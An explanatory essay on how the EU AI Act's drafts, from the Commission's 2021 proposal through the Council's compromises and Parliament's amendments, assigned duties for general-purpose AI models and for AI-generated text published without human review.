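# General-purpose AI models and unreviewed AI output under the EU AI Act

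## How the 2021 proposal sorted AI by use, and why general-purpose models did not fit

The EU AI Act is the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence. The European Commission, the EU's executive body, proposed it on 21 April 2021. After three years of negotiation, the final text appeared in the EU's Official Journal in July 2024 as Regulation (EU) 2024/1689. The law covers almost every sector of the economy and applies to companies outside Europe that sell AI in the EU or whose systems produce output for use there. It is based on the idea that the danger of an AI system depends mostly on what people use it for, so a system that ranks job applicants faces strict rules, while a spam filter faces almost none.

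Two developments have made that idea harder to apply. Companies began to sell AI models with no single use, and lawmakers had to decide which duties the makers of such models should bear. These models also produce text and other output in such volume that much of it reaches people, or takes effect, before a human has checked it, and lawmakers had to address that too. Both problems stem from the structure of the 2021 draft.

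### How the EU makes a law

The Commission writes the first draft of a law of this kind. The European Parliament, whose members EU citizens elect, and the Council of the European Union, where ministers from the national governments sit, then amend the draft and must agree on one text. Each settles its own position first. Madiega (2023), in *Parliament's negotiating position on the artificial intelligence act*, explained that two parliamentary committees, one for the internal market and one for civil liberties, prepared a joint report, and that a vote of the full house would then fix Parliament's position for talks with the Council. Those talks, called the trilogue, include the Commission and take place behind closed doors. Both bodies then vote on the negotiated text. Parliament approved the AI Act on 13 March 2024 by 523 votes to 46, with 49 abstentions (Gstrein, Haleem and Zwitter, 2024,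 *General-purpose AI regulation and the European Union AI Act*), and the Council approved it on 21 May.

In an EU law, the articles and annexes are binding and the recitals are not, a difference that turned out to matter a good deal for the makers of general-purpose models. Recitals are the numbered paragraphs before the articles. They explain the lawmakers' aims and help courts interpret the articles, but no authority can fine a company for ignoring one.

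### Four classes of use

The European Commission took its method from product safety law, which covers things like toys, lifts and medical devices. Under that law, a manufacturer checks a product against fixed requirements before sale, attaches the CE mark, and may then sell it anywhere in the EU. The Commission's *Explanatory Memorandum*, which accompanied the draft, explains why it treated AI in a similar way. Some governments were already considering their own AI rules, and differing national laws would have split the single market. The Commission also wanted to keep costs down, so it would impose burdens "only when an AI system is likely to pose high risks".

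The drafters identified those systems by their intended purpose. The European Commission's *Proposal for a Regulation laying down harmonised rules on artificial intelligence* (2021) defined this as the use for which the provider intends a system, as described in the provider's instructions, sales material and technical documentation. A provider's own documents therefore largely determined which rules its product faced. The draft also contained a wider concept, "reasonably foreseeable misuse", which did not move a system into a stricter class but required providers of systems already classed as high-risk to assess the risks of misuse too.

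The proposal's highest risk tier contained four banned practices, and each ban specified a purpose. Nobody could sell or use AI that uses subliminal techniques to distort people's behaviour harmfully, or that exploits the vulnerabilities of children or disabled people to do so. Public authorities could not score people's trustworthiness and then treat them badly in unrelated or disproportionate ways. Police could not use live facial recognition and similar remote identification in public places, except to search for specific victims such as missing children, to prevent an imminent threat to life or a terrorist attack, or to find suspects in serious crimes.

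Most of the proposal's substance concerned high-risk AI systems. A system was high-risk if it was a safety component of a regulated product, or was itself such a product, and the product already needed an outside safety assessment. It was also high-risk if its use appeared in Annex III, which covered eight areas: biometric identification, critical infrastructure, education, employment, essential services, policing, migration and the courts. Each of the annex's 21 entries contained the word "intended". The Commission could add entries later without a new law, but only within the eight areas, and the first criterion it had to weigh was the system's intended purpose. It could not have used this power to add a model that had no particular use.

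The next tier down was a short list of transparency duties in Article 52. Providers of systems meant to interact with people had to make sure that people knew they were dealing with an AI, unless this was obvious. Anyone who used a system to recognise emotions or sort people by biometric traits had to tell the people exposed to it. Anyone who used AI to make a deepfake had to disclose that the content was artificial. The draft defined a deepfake as image, audio or video content that resembles real people, places or events and would falsely appear authentic. Exceptions protected freedom of expression and the arts. The Commission's definition of an AI system covered any software of the listed technical kinds that generates "content", but the definition of a deepfake left out text, so a machine-written article needed no label, whether true or false.

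For all other systems, the draft only encouraged voluntary measures. Article 69 asked the Commission and the member states to promote codes of conduct under which companies might apply the high-risk requirements to these systems. Even these codes were to follow "the intended purpose of the systems".

### Who answers for a system

The draft divided responsibility mainly between the provider and the deployer, then called the "user". The provider develops an AI system, or has it developed, and places it on the market under its own name. The deployer uses the system under its own authority for professional purposes. A hospital that buys diagnostic software is a deployer, while a person who plays with an image generator at home is neither.

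The provider of a high-risk system had most of the duties. It had to manage risks over the system's whole life, use good training data, write technical documentation, design for human oversight, and test for accuracy and security. Before sale it had to assess its own compliance (outside assessors were involved mainly for biometric identification and regulated products), attach the CE mark and, for the Annex III uses, register the system in a public EU database. The deployer had fewer duties. It had to follow the instructions, feed in relevant data, monitor the system, keep its logs, and stop using it and report the problem if something went seriously wrong. Fines for most breaches could reach €20 million or 4 per cent of worldwide turnover, whichever was higher. Fines for banned practices and for breaches of the training-data rules could reach €30 million or 6 per cent.

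Article 28 also allowed responsibility to move between companies. A company became the provider of a high-risk system if it put the system on the market under its own name, changed an existing system's purpose or modified it substantially. In the last two cases, the original provider no longer counted as one. This is sensible for a product like a lift or a scanner, which one manufacturer designs for one job.

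### One model inside many products

The scheme suited most of the AI on sale when the Commission began its work reasonably well. Gstrein and colleagues describe how developers of traditional machine learning needed a new set of labelled data and a new model for each task. These models generalised poorly. One that detected brain tumours well in scans from one medical centre did markedly worse on similar scans from another. Anyone who knows what such a system is for usually also knows who built it and what data they used.

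A general-purpose AI model breaks that link. Its developer trains it on a huge and varied body of data, mostly text in the case of a language model, until it can do many things that nobody programmed individually, such as summarising, translating, answering questions or writing computer code. The developer then sells access over the internet or releases the model for others to run. Another company, the downstream provider, writes instructions for the model, perhaps trains it further on its own examples, adds an interface and sells the result under its own brand. The model is a component, and the AI system is the finished product built around it. One model can be used in thousands of products, whose makers may have only their supplier in common.

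OpenAI had offered its language model GPT-3 to businesses since 2020, so the technology was already known when the Commission published its draft. It drew wide public attention later, after ChatGPT was released in November 2022 and reached an estimated 100 million monthly users by January 2023. In *General-purpose artificial intelligence*, Madiega (2023) told members of Parliament that such technologies were changing how companies build and deploy AI.

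Suppose one company makes a language model and three others build on it. One sells a tool that screens CVs for employers. Another sells a writing aid for novelists. The third, a news publisher, has built a tool that writes short articles and posts them on the publisher's own site. The 2021 draft would have assigned duties as follows.

| Product | Class | Company that builds the product | Professional who uses it | Maker of the model |
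|---|---|---|---|---|
| CV-screening tool | High-risk, under the recruitment entry in Annex III | All the provider duties, from data quality to the CE mark | The employer follows instructions, monitors, keeps logs and reports serious incidents | No binding duty |
| Novel-writing aid | Everything else, or transparency if it chats with the writer | At most, a notice that the writer is dealing with an AI | None | No binding duty |
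| News site | Everything else | None for articles | The publisher discloses deepfake pictures, audio or video, but not generated text | No binding duty |

The last column follows from the definitions. The model's maker is not the provider of the CV tool, because another company markets the tool under its own name. Even if one calls the bare model an AI system and its maker a provider, the model is not high-risk, because its documentation includes no listed use. This gave the maker a reason to keep its sales material vague, since recommending the model for hiring in a brochure might have made the maker subject to the full set of duties.

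The Commission wrote in recital 60 that third parties, including those who supply "pre-trained models and data", "should cooperate, as appropriate" with providers and deployers, but no article made this an obligation. The documentation rules in Annex IV instead required the provider of a high-risk system to record which pre-trained tools it had taken from others and how it had used or changed them.

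So the vendor of the CV tool was responsible for a component it had not made and could not inspect. Article 10 required training data to be "relevant, representative, free of errors and complete", and breaches carried the highest fines in the draft. The vendor could meet that standard for a few thousand CVs of its own, but hardly for the mass of text used to train the language model, which it had never seen. If the model marked down applicants with foreign names, the vendor might detect this in tests and work around it, but only the model's maker could correct it at the source. The vendors of other hiring tools built on the same model would each have to find the fault for themselves.

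The draft left a further gap when employers used a general-purpose tool directly instead of going through a vendor. A personnel manager might, for example, paste CVs into a general chatbot and ask for the best five. Article 28 would have made the employer a provider if it had changed the purpose of a high-risk system, but the chatbot was not high-risk because its provider never intended it for recruitment. A regulator might have argued that the employer had put a new high-risk system into service under its own name. On a literal reading, though, the employer had a reasonable argument that nobody owed the applicants anything under the draft, even though they faced much the same risk as with a purpose-built tool.

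There is still a good case for regulating AI by use, as the Commission proposed, because the harm from a poor output depends on what it is used for. A poor plot suggestion wastes a minute of a novelist's time, while a poor ranking can lose an applicant a job. The vendor of the hiring tool also knows the vacancy, the country and the employer, which the maker of the model does not. The law therefore needs rules on use, but the draft's weakness was that it had no others. Gstrein and colleagues trace the problem to the definition, since AI without a specific purpose cannot be assigned a risk class. Boine and Rolnick (2023), in *General Purpose AI systems in the AI Act*, compared the attempt to make it fit with pushing a square peg into a round hole. Member state governments noticed the problem early, and by the end of 2021 the Council of the European Union (2021) had drafted a separate article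 on general-purpose AI systems. Binding duties on the models themselves came only with the final Act.

### Human oversight and human review

Article 14 of the draft required human oversight but, like the other heavy requirements, applied only to high-risk systems. Providers had to design these systems so that people could effectively oversee them during use, either by building in the means or by specifying measures for the deployer to take. Overseers had to be able to understand the system's capacities and limits and watch for malfunctions. They had to stay aware of automation bias, the tendency to rely too readily on a machine's output. They also had to be able to interpret the output correctly, to disregard, override or reverse it, and to halt the system with a stop button or something similar. The EU AI Act's *Article 14* still opens with the same design requirement, although lawmakers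 have since postponed its start to December 2027 for the Annex III uses and August 2028 for regulated products.

None of this requires human review, in which a person examines the substance of a particular output, such as an article, a letter or a ranking, before it is released or takes effect. An employer could let the CV tool reject four thousand applicants overnight and arguably still satisfy Article 14, provided that a competent person could monitor the tool, understand its results and reverse them. (The EU's data protection law separately limits fully automated decisions.) At the news site, an editor who reads each generated article before it goes online is carrying out human review, even though Article 14 never applied to that system. The publisher would break no rule in the 2021 draft if the editor stopped reading them.

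The Commission did require a check of individual outputs for remote biometric identification. Under Article 14(5), a deployer could take no action on a match until at least two people had verified and confirmed it. A mistaken match could lead directly to the arrest of the wrong person, and the drafters evidently thought a stop button was not enough. They wrote no such rule for the other uses listed in Annex III or for generated text.

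## The Council's drafts, 2021 to 2022

The presidency of the Council rotates among the member states every six months, and the government holding it drafts compromise texts for the others to comment on. Slovenia, France and the Czech Republic held it in turn while the Council worked out its position on the AI Act, and each rewrote the rules on general-purpose systems. Slovenia's draft put almost no duties on the makers of these systems. A year later the member states agreed that the high-risk requirements would apply to general-purpose systems, but only after the Commission had worked out how to apply them.

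### Slovenia: responsibility follows the purpose

Eighteen governments sent the Slovenian presidency written comments on the opening articles of the Commission's proposal. Several noted, according to the Council of the EU's *Progress report* (2021), that providers would carry most of the obligations. The presidency thought this might need to be reconsidered, since AI systems pass through complex supply chains and it is often hard to tell where one company's part ends. For example, when a company builds another company's general-purpose system into its own product, the original maker may have little or no influence over whether that product complies with the law.

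Slovenia presented a new Article 52a to the other governments on 30 November 2021. France later reproduced the article, struck through, in the Council of the EU's *Text de compromis de la présidence* (2022). Under the article, selling or using a general-purpose system would not "by themselves only" bring that system under the Act. The provider would be whoever gave the system a regulated purpose by selling it under their own name for that purpose, building it into a product or using it that way. The reason given in the accompanying recital, quoted in Open Future's *Slovenian presidency proposal to exclude GPAI from scope* (2021), was that these systems "should not be considered as having an intended purpose", which left them outside all of the Commission's risk classes.

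The article closed one gap in the Commission's draft. If a personnel manager had pasted CVs into a general chatbot, the employer would have become a provider and so been answerable to the applicants. But the employer would have had to document the model's training data and vouch for its accuracy without having access to the model. The article explicitly exempted the model's maker but left the vendor of a CV-screening tool no better off than before.

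Early readers disagreed about how much this mattered. Brussels Privacy Hub's *How the EU Council is rewriting the AI Act*, published a week after the draft, described the article as excluding all general-purpose systems from the Act. Kazim and colleagues (2022), in *Eyes of a peacock’s feather*, found much of the Commission's text unchanged and commented mainly on national security, research and manipulation. A commenter in *How do they define general purpose AI systems?*, a discussion on the Effective Altruism Forum, called the change "a double-edged sword". By itself, it would let companies avoid conformity assessment, the compliance check before sale, for the systems that most needed it. It also created a legal category for these systems, so lawmakers could write duties for them without burdening simpler AI, and France wrote such duties within six months.

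### France: possible use instead of intended purpose

The French presidency circulated its replacement, Articles 4a to 4c, on 13 May 2022. The presidency wanted a fairer balance between the makers of general-purpose systems and the companies that build high-risk products on them. Its rules covered any general-purpose system that "may be used" as a high-risk system or as a component of one. Almost any capable language model could meet that test, because it could help to screen job applicants or mark exams. Makers were to read "possible use" wherever the high-risk rules referred to a system's intended purpose, so a maker could no longer avoid duties by not stating what its system was for.

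France's draft imposed only part of the high-risk regime. The maker had to manage risks, follow the rules on training data, write technical documentation and instructions, and make the system accurate and secure. It also had to assess its own compliance, register the system, attach the CE mark and monitor the system after sale. It did not have to build in automatic logging, run a formal quality management system or, more surprisingly, design for human oversight under Article 14, though the instructions had to describe the oversight measures. This selection makes some sense, because a model's maker can keep records of its training data before it has any customers, but can hardly design the screen on which a recruiter will supervise a hiring tool.

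The maker also had to cooperate with companies that built high-risk systems on its product and give them "the necessary information". The Commission had mentioned such cooperation only in a recital. France made it binding, but added that cooperation should preserve trade secrets "as appropriate". A reluctant maker could have used those words to withhold the composition of its training data, which is among the things a hiring tool's vendor most needs to know.

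Small and medium-sized companies were exempt from all of these requirements. This spared start-ups much paperwork, but a company's size is a poor guide to how widely its model is used, because a few dozen people can train a model that thousands of products depend on.

### The Czech general approach

The Czech presidency took over in July 2022 and kept the French structure. Under the Council of the EU's *Third Presidency compromise text* (2022), circulated in September, the high-risk requirements would no longer apply to general-purpose systems directly, but only after the Commission adopted an implementing act, a set of detailed rules that it issues under powers granted by the main law. The Czech presidency also stopped larger companies from using small partner firms to claim the exemption for small companies.

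The member states' ambassadors approved the final text unanimously on 18 November, and ministers adopted it on 6 December as the Council's general approach, its position for the talks with Parliament. OpenAI released ChatGPT, the product that made general-purpose AI famous, on 30 November, after the governments had settled the wording of their rules for such AI.

Under the Council of the EU's *General approach* (2022), the maker of a language model inside a CV-screening tool would have asked whether anyone could use the model in a regulated product or for a purpose in Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. They could, because recruitment is on the list. No requirements would have applied immediately. The Commission would have had up to 18 months from the law's entry into force to consult, assess the likely impact and write its implementing act. A committee of national officials would have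 voted on the draft, so governments would have kept "the final say". The Act as a whole would have applied after 36 months, leaving companies at least 18 months to prepare if the Commission met its deadline.

The maker would then have had to meet the Commission's adapted version of the high-risk requirements. These now included logging and human oversight, which France had left out. The maker would also have had to check its own documentation, sign a declaration of conformity, register the system, attach the CE mark and keep the records for ten years. A breach would have carried the same maximum fine as most breaches under the Commission's draft.

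The vendor of the CV tool would have become the provider of a new high-risk system, with all the duties for the finished product. The Council's Article 23a released the original provider in some cases, but not where another company turned a general-purpose system into a high-risk one. Both companies would therefore have had duties, and the Commission could have issued further rules on what information the original provider must give the vendor.

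This was flexible, which is an advantage when the technology changes faster than the law, but ministers voted for duties whose content nobody yet knew. The main duties applied only from the date of the implementing act, so they would not have begun if the Commission had missed its deadline.

The general approach also changed the test for high-risk systems. A system listed in Annex III would not be classed as high-risk if its output was "purely accessory" to a decision and therefore unlikely to cause significant risk. The Commission was to specify the circumstances within a year. Classification would then have depended partly on how people used the output. For example, the vendor of a tool that ranks CVs might have argued that recruiters read every CV themselves and treat the ranking as a hint, but the article contained no test of whether they did.

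### The good-faith exclusion

Article 4c exempted a provider from these duties, set out in Article 4b, if it had "explicitly excluded all high-risk uses" in its instructions or in the information accompanying the system. The wording in the French version had been "any high-risk uses", which a company might have read as requiring it to exclude only one.

Suppose a company sells a general chatbot, and its terms of use forbid customers to make hiring decisions with it. The exemption applied only if the maker excluded every high-risk use, and customers could still use this chatbot to mark exams or score loan applicants. The company would therefore have owed all the duties, including those for hiring. Its lawyers would presumably have added a sentence forbidding every use in Annex III and every safety function in a regulated product. Such a sentence is easy to add, and terms of use probably count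 as accompanying information.

The maker also had to exclude these uses in good faith. A maker whose sales staff showed recruiters how well the chatbot ranks CVs had plainly not done so. The case is harder if the maker sincerely objects to the use but knows that its product is good at it. Article 4c withheld the exemption if the provider had "sufficient reasons to consider that the system may be misused". Taken literally, this left the exemption only to makers of systems too limited to be worth misusing, since the maker of any capable chatbot can hardly doubt that some personnel manager will use it to rank CVs.

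The Council did not define "sufficient reasons", so the same wording could have covered almost every large language model or almost none. If a regulator had looked for specific evidence, such as complaints or usage data, nearly every maker could have avoided Article 4b by adding one sentence to its terms.

The exemption would also have given makers a reason not to look for misuse. A provider that detected misuse, or was told of it, had to take "all necessary and proportionate measures" to prevent more of it. The chatbot's maker might have closed accounts, or trained the model to refuse to rank applicants. France had required action only against "statistically significant trends" of misuse, a condition the Czech presidency dropped. But the exemption released the maker from Article 4b, which contained the duty to monitor a system after sale. A company that never studied how customers used its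 chatbot would have detected little misuse, and could more easily have claimed good faith.

An employer that ignored the terms and used the chatbot in recruitment would probably have become the provider of a high-risk system under Article 23a. It could not have demanded information from the maker, because the maker's duty to provide it was also in Article 4b. Rejected applicants could have held the employer responsible, even though it could not inspect or repair the model.

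### Who should bear the burden

Article 4c was a compromise in a dispute over whether the maker of a general-purpose system or the company that uses it for a particular purpose should be responsible for the result. Industry mostly wanted the responsibility to fall on the company using the system. Shortly before the ministers' vote, BusinessEurope (2022), the federation of European employers' organisations, objected that the general-purpose rules contradicted the Act's risk-based logic. On that logic, if the danger comes from how a system is used, the law should regulate whoever chooses the use. The maker of a language model does not know whether a customer will use it to write advertisements or assess asylum claims, and preparing for every possibility would be expensive.

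The US government took a similar view in an unofficial paper sent to the Commission and some EU capitals, which Euractiv reported on in October 2022. The paper argued that risk-management duties would be very burdensome for makers of general-purpose systems and in some cases impossible to meet.

The Future of Life Institute's *General Purpose AI and the AI Act* (2022), a position paper from a non-profit that campaigns on the risks of advanced AI, argued for placing duties on the maker because only the maker knows the training data and can correct the model itself. The commenter on the Effective Altruism Forum had similarly argued that, under the Slovenian draft, a downstream company could not complete parts of a conformity assessment unless the maker changed the system. If the law holds only the vendor responsible, a large supplier also has little reason to open its records when a small vendor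 asks.

The two sides were largely talking about different faults. The maker has to correct a bias that comes from the training data. But if a vendor tells a sound model to favour candidates with no career gaps, and the tool then rejects mothers returning to work, the vendor has to correct it. A sensible law would give each company the duties it alone can carry out. The French selection came closer to this than the Czech text, which left the choice to the Commission. But even France asked the maker to manage risks that depend on a customer it may not know.

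The French and Czech definitions explicitly covered open-source models, which developers publish for anyone to download, change and build on, often for free. BusinessEurope complained that nobody knew how the rules would affect open source. In *The EU's attempt to regulate open-source AI is counterproductive* (2022), Alex Engler of the Brookings Institution argued that the legal burden would discourage contributors and leave more of the field to large technology companies. A developer who publishes a model for free may have no income to pay for compliance and no means of monitoring what people do with their copies. The good-faith exclusion would not have helped much either, because an open-source licence, as usually defined, cannot forbid particular fields of use.

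A fault in a free model spreads as far as one in a paid model, and the developer cannot recall copies of the free model. The vendor of a hiring tool can test an open model thoroughly and retrain it, which weakens the claim that only the developer can fix it. But the vendor still cannot see the training data unless the developer publishes that too. This suggests lighter duties for open models, centred on documentation, but the Council's drafts made no such distinction.

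Academic critics, including Boine and Rolnick, doubted that the high-risk duties could fit a general-purpose system, whoever had to carry them out. The duties assumed a known use. Article 9 asked providers to identify risks "in view of the intended purpose", and Article 15 required a level of accuracy appropriate to that purpose. Training data had to suit the place and setting where the system would be used. A single accuracy figure for a general-purpose model means little, because an error rate that is tolerable in sorting applications for a summer job may be disastrous in helping to decide an asylum claim. Reading "intended purpose" as "possible use" only meant that the maker had to repeat the assessment for every use on the high-risk list.

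The Council's definition had a related weakness. It covered systems intended to perform "generally applicable functions such as image and speech recognition", so a dictation program that only turns speech into text could have counted as general-purpose because both doctors and journalists use it. *A Proposal for a Definition of General Purpose Artificial Intelligence Systems* (Gutierrez, Aguirre and colleagues, 2022) instead defined a general-purpose system as one that can do, or be adapted to do, a range of distinct tasks, including some that nobody specifically trained it for. This definition would exclude the dictation program but still cover the language model.

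The implementing act in the Czech draft partly met the critics' objections, because it would have let the Commission adapt duties that made no sense for a system with many uses. The Commission would still have had to start from requirements written for systems with one use. The Council took Article 4b into the trilogue in 2023, where Parliament proposed a separate Article 28b for foundation models.

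## The proposal to treat unreviewed AI text as high-risk, 2022 to early 2023

Before Parliament settled on separate duties for foundation models, its negotiators tried to regulate text generators by adding them to Annex III, the list of high-risk uses. The entry they drafted covered systems that write convincing articles, novels or scientific papers with little human help. One version exempted systems whose output a person reviews before publication, so a text generator would have had high-risk duties only if its output went unreviewed. The Commission's proposal had required human review only for biometric matches, as one duty among many.

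### From "AI authors" to human review

Two MEPs, the Italian social democrat Brando Benifei and the Romanian liberal Dragoş Tudorache, led Parliament's work on the Act as co-rapporteurs, the members who draft the committees' report and later negotiate for Parliament. Their first text, the European Parliament's *Draft Report* (2022), was dated 20 April 2022, seven months before ChatGPT came out. Its Amendment 297 added a new heading to Annex III, "Other applications", with one entry for generated text and another for deepfake audio and video.

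The rapporteurs justified both entries by citing the systems' "potential for deception". They wanted deepfakes of real people and editorial content by "AI authors" to be subject to the high-risk duties as well as transparency duties. They thought compliance would make such systems more trustworthy and help them sell, so they did not regard the high-risk label as a punishment. They also refused to exempt general-purpose AI from the Act, and suggested that a provider unable to meet its duties for objective reasons could agree with users to share them.

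Amendment 297 had no exemptions, so it applied whether or not an editor had checked the text. On 13 June 2022 each rapporteur tabled a softer version. Amendment 3237, from Tudorache and nine others, exempted systems "used exclusively for content that undergoes human review", provided that a person or company established in the EU was liable for the publication or held editorial responsibility for it. Amendment 3238, from Benifei and twelve others, had no exemption for review but did not cover text that forms part of an "evidently artistic, creative or fictional" work. Both amendments appear on Parltrack, a website that republishes Parliament's records, the first in *Activities of Dragoş TUDORACHE related to 2021/0106(COD)* and the second in *Activities of Brando BENIFEI related to 2021/0106(COD)*. The committees had about 3,000 amendments to debate when they met on 30 June, according to Agence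 Europe's *Artificial intelligence, MEPs insist on importance of impact assessments*. These two attracted little notice until the following winter.

Benifei's exemption fits the rapporteurs' original reason, because even an AI-written novel deceives nobody about real events. Tudorache's fits less well, because a reader who takes an AI-written article for a journalist's work is just as mistaken if an editor checked it first. His exemption makes more sense if the main worry is that nobody is responsible for the text. An editor can catch a false accusation, and a publisher whom the victim can sue has a reason to employ an editor.

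### The wording

Both amendments kept the draft report's description of the systems, which began with "intended to be used to generate". This referred to the provider's intention. A company that sells a program for writing news articles plainly has that intention. The maker of a general chatbot intends it to write whatever the user asks for, and the amendments did not settle whether that was enough. The wording could also be read as requiring the provider to intend the text to pass as human work, or only to intend the system to generate text that happens to do so.

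The system had to work from "limited human input", but the amendments set no threshold for what counted as limited. A one-line request surely counts and a ten-page outline probably does not, but a reporter's interview notes for an article fall somewhere in between. The output also had to be "complex text content", with news articles, opinion articles, novels, scripts and scientific papers given as examples. A speech or a company report could presumably have qualified too.

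The last element was that the text "would falsely appear to a person to be human-generated and authentic". This was mainly a test of who wrote the text, although the word "authentic" leaves some doubt, so it could have covered an accurate article by an AI but not a dishonest one by a human. A publisher could apparently have avoided the category by labelling its articles as machine-made, since they would then not falsely appear to be human-written. It was also unclear whether the "person" was the user who requested the text, who knows that a machine wrote it, or a later reader, who may not.

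Because Tudorache's exemption used the word "exclusively", a system that produced a thousand checked articles and one unchecked article would have lost it. The amendment did not define human review, so it was unclear whether a reviewer had to verify every fact or could merely glance at the headline. The liability condition was probably less strict than it sounds, because the ordinary law of most countries already makes somebody liable for what a publication contains. But it would have excluded anonymous sites and, because of the words "established in the Union", publishers abroad. A New York newspaper with careful editors and European readers would have needed someone in the EU to take responsibility. The exemption also referred only to publication, so a system that writes letters to individual customers might not have qualified even if staff read every letter.

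### Four cases

The table applies the two amendments to four cases, assuming that nobody labels the text as AI-generated.

| Case | Amendment 3237 (Tudorache) | Amendment 3238 (Benifei) |
|---|---|---|
| A person drafts an email with ChatGPT | Unclear, and the review exemption would probably not help | Unclear, and the artistic exemption does not apply |
| A news site posts AI articles that nobody reads first | High-risk | High-risk |
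| A newspaper's editor checks every AI draft | Exempt, if the tool has no unreviewed uses and someone in the EU is responsible | High-risk |
| An AI system writes a novel | High-risk, unless the system's output always undergoes review and someone in the EU is responsible | Exempt |

The email is the hardest case because the label applied to the system rather than to each text. The sender may review the email carefully, but other customers use the same model without reading its output, so the system is not used "exclusively" for reviewed content. Whether the entry covers the system therefore depends on whether an email is complex enough, and on whose impression of it counts. If the entry did cover ChatGPT, OpenAI would have had a provider's duties, and a company whose staff wrote such emails at work would have had a deployer's duties. A person writing privately would have had none.

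Under the Commission's proposal, the publisher of the automated news site would have had no duties for its generated articles. Under either amendment, the publisher would have become the provider of a high-risk system if it had built its own tool.

Amendment 3238 would also have classed the newspaper's tool as high-risk, which is a strange result when an editor reads everything it writes. Amendment 3237 would have avoided this, at least for a newspaper that builds its own tool and can make sure that nothing is published unread. If a newspaper bought the tool, its classification would have depended on whether the vendor's other customers also reviewed the text.

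Tudorache's group exempted evidently artistic films from the deepfake entry but gave written fiction no such exemption. A publishing house normally edits its books and takes responsibility for them, so it could have met the conditions with a tool of its own, but someone who has a system write fifty novels and uploads them unread to an online shop could not. Benifei's group would have exempted both. But its exemption depended on the content, and a provider has to classify its system before sale. A general text generator may write a novel for one customer and a news article for the next, and the amendment did not explain how to classify it.

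### What the high-risk label would have required

The Berkman Klein Center (2023), a research centre at Harvard University, contrasted the conformity assessments and data-quality rules for high-risk systems with the "relatively minimal" transparency duties for chatbots and deepfakes. A text generator listed as high-risk would have moved from the lighter rules to the stricter ones, and its provider would have had to meet all the Commission's proposed requirements for providers of high-risk systems, including risk management, accuracy testing and the CE mark.

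Some of these duties are hard to apply to prose. A tester can count the factual errors in a news article, but accuracy has no obvious meaning for an opinion article or a film script. The data rules were also a problem, although the rapporteurs had softened the requirement for error-free training data to an objective to be pursued "to the best extent possible".

More importantly, the label would not have required human review, because Article 14 required only that someone could supervise the system. A news site could have done the paperwork, appointed a supervisor and kept publishing articles that nobody had read. In effect, a publisher could have chosen between having editors check the text and meeting the high-risk duties. The Commission's impact assessment, as reported in TechHQ's *EU AI Act*, put the cost of compliance at 4 to 5 per cent of the investment in a high-risk application, plus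 up to another 2 to 5 per cent for verification. For a site that posts thousands of articles a day, that might well have been cheaper than employing editors.

### The February 2023 compromise and its critics

On 6 February 2023 the rapporteurs circulated a compromise version of Annex III to replace the competing amendments. PYMNTS's *EU Parliament Considers Amendments to AI Act*, citing the news site Euractiv, reported that it had a category for generative AI such as ChatGPT. *A Preview into the European Parliament's Position on the EU's AI Act*, on the law firm Covington's blog Inside Privacy, quotes the entry from a draft dated 15 February. The entry was almost word for word Tudorache's version. The rapporteurs had kept the human-review exemption but dropped the words "established in the Union", so the New York newspaper could now have used the exemption. The artistic exemption applied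 only to audio and video.

A week after the text circulated, Patrick Grady attacked it in *ChatGPT Amendment Shows the EU is Regulating by Outrage* (2023), an opinion piece for the Center for Data Innovation, a technology policy think tank. He thought legislators had panicked and were about to burden harmless tools, including the text corrector Grammarly, the programming assistant GitHub Copilot, a speech-writing tool and a tool that summarises documents for litigators. He argued that invented content is harmless in a novel but harmful in a scientific journal, and that the proposal ignored this difference. He would have left misinformation to more specific laws such as the Digital Services Act, which regulates online platforms.

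Grady was right that the entry treated novels and scientific articles alike, which was odd in a law that otherwise classified AI uses by the harm they could do. His list of tools is less convincing. Grammarly mostly works on text a person has already written, which is more than "limited human input". The speech-writing tool is a better example, because the audience will usually assume the speaker or an aide wrote the speech. But Grady did not mention the exemption for human review, and a speaker normally reads a speech before giving it.

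In *No, the EU is not regulating AI by outrage*, an issue of his newsletter on AI regulation, Aleksandr Tiulkanov (2023) replied after finding the two amendments of June 2022 on Parliament's website. He concluded that ChatGPT was "obviously" outside both. He pointed out that ChatGPT publishes nothing by itself but shows its answer to the user, who decides whether to use it. The user also knows that the answer comes from a machine, so it cannot falsely appear human-made to them. Tiulkanov regarded it as a separate matter if the user later passed the answer off as their own work.

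This is a fair reading of the wording, though less obvious than Tiulkanov thought. It treats the user as the "person", while the rapporteurs had been worried about "AI authors", whose work deceives readers. It also treats seeing a text as reviewing it, and does not account for the word "exclusively".

Tiulkanov also argued from the Council's exemption for systems whose output is "purely accessory" to a decision, which he took to cover any system that leaves the decision to a human. But according to Deloitte's *Key developments proposed for the EU AI Act*, the Council's recital described outputs of "negligible or minor relevance" to the action or decision, and an article that an editor publishes unchanged is not a minor part of the publication.

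A better reason to doubt that ordinary chatbot use would count as high-risk was that the Parliament drafts that Inside Privacy summarised also narrowed Annex III as a whole. A listed system would be high-risk only if it posed a significant risk of harm to people's health, safety or fundamental rights. A provider could have argued that help with emails poses no such risk. The same condition might also have excluded many automated news sites, since an accurate article about a football match doesn't threaten anyone's rights.

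A professor of ethics and technology at the Hertie School in Berlin, commenting on Tiulkanov's article, praised his research but thought people exaggerated how onerous the high-risk duties were. That may be true for a program with one job, but the Commission's percentages give little indication of the cost of meeting the same rules for a model with thousands of uses.

### The heading "Other applications"

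Tiulkanov objected separately to the new entry's heading, "Other applications". The Commission could extend Annex III only within its eight areas, and this heading would have added a ninth with no defined subject. He saw some benefit in this, because the Commission could have reacted quickly to a new danger. But it could also have added almost any kind of AI system without the usual vote in Parliament and the Council, leaving developers with little idea what to expect.

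The catch-all ninth area would have weakened the clearest limit on the Commission's power to add systems to the high-risk list, which was that they had to fall within one of eight areas. Some limit would have remained, because the Commission's proposal also required any addition to pose a risk at least comparable to that of the systems already listed. The rapporteurs could have avoided the problem by calling the ninth area "generated media", which would have covered text generators.

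### Unattended software and unseen customers

Tiulkanov's main argument depended on a person using the chatbot directly. One reader replied beneath his article that ChatGPT with a human interface might be out of scope, but that the future lay in automated applications built on similar engines. In such an application, a program requests text from the model and posts or sends it without anyone reading it first. Businesses could already buy this kind of access to OpenAI's models. The entry could therefore have covered a model that supplied text automatically to a news site, but not the same model in a chat window.

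The entry classified systems, and the provider had to do so before sale, when the maker of a text generator cannot know whether its customers will review what it writes. Even after sale, the provider may see how many articles a customer generates but not whether an editor reads them. It could require review in its contracts, but if one customer ignores that requirement, the system is not "exclusively" used for reviewed content. A sensible rule might have put the duties on whoever removed human review from the process.

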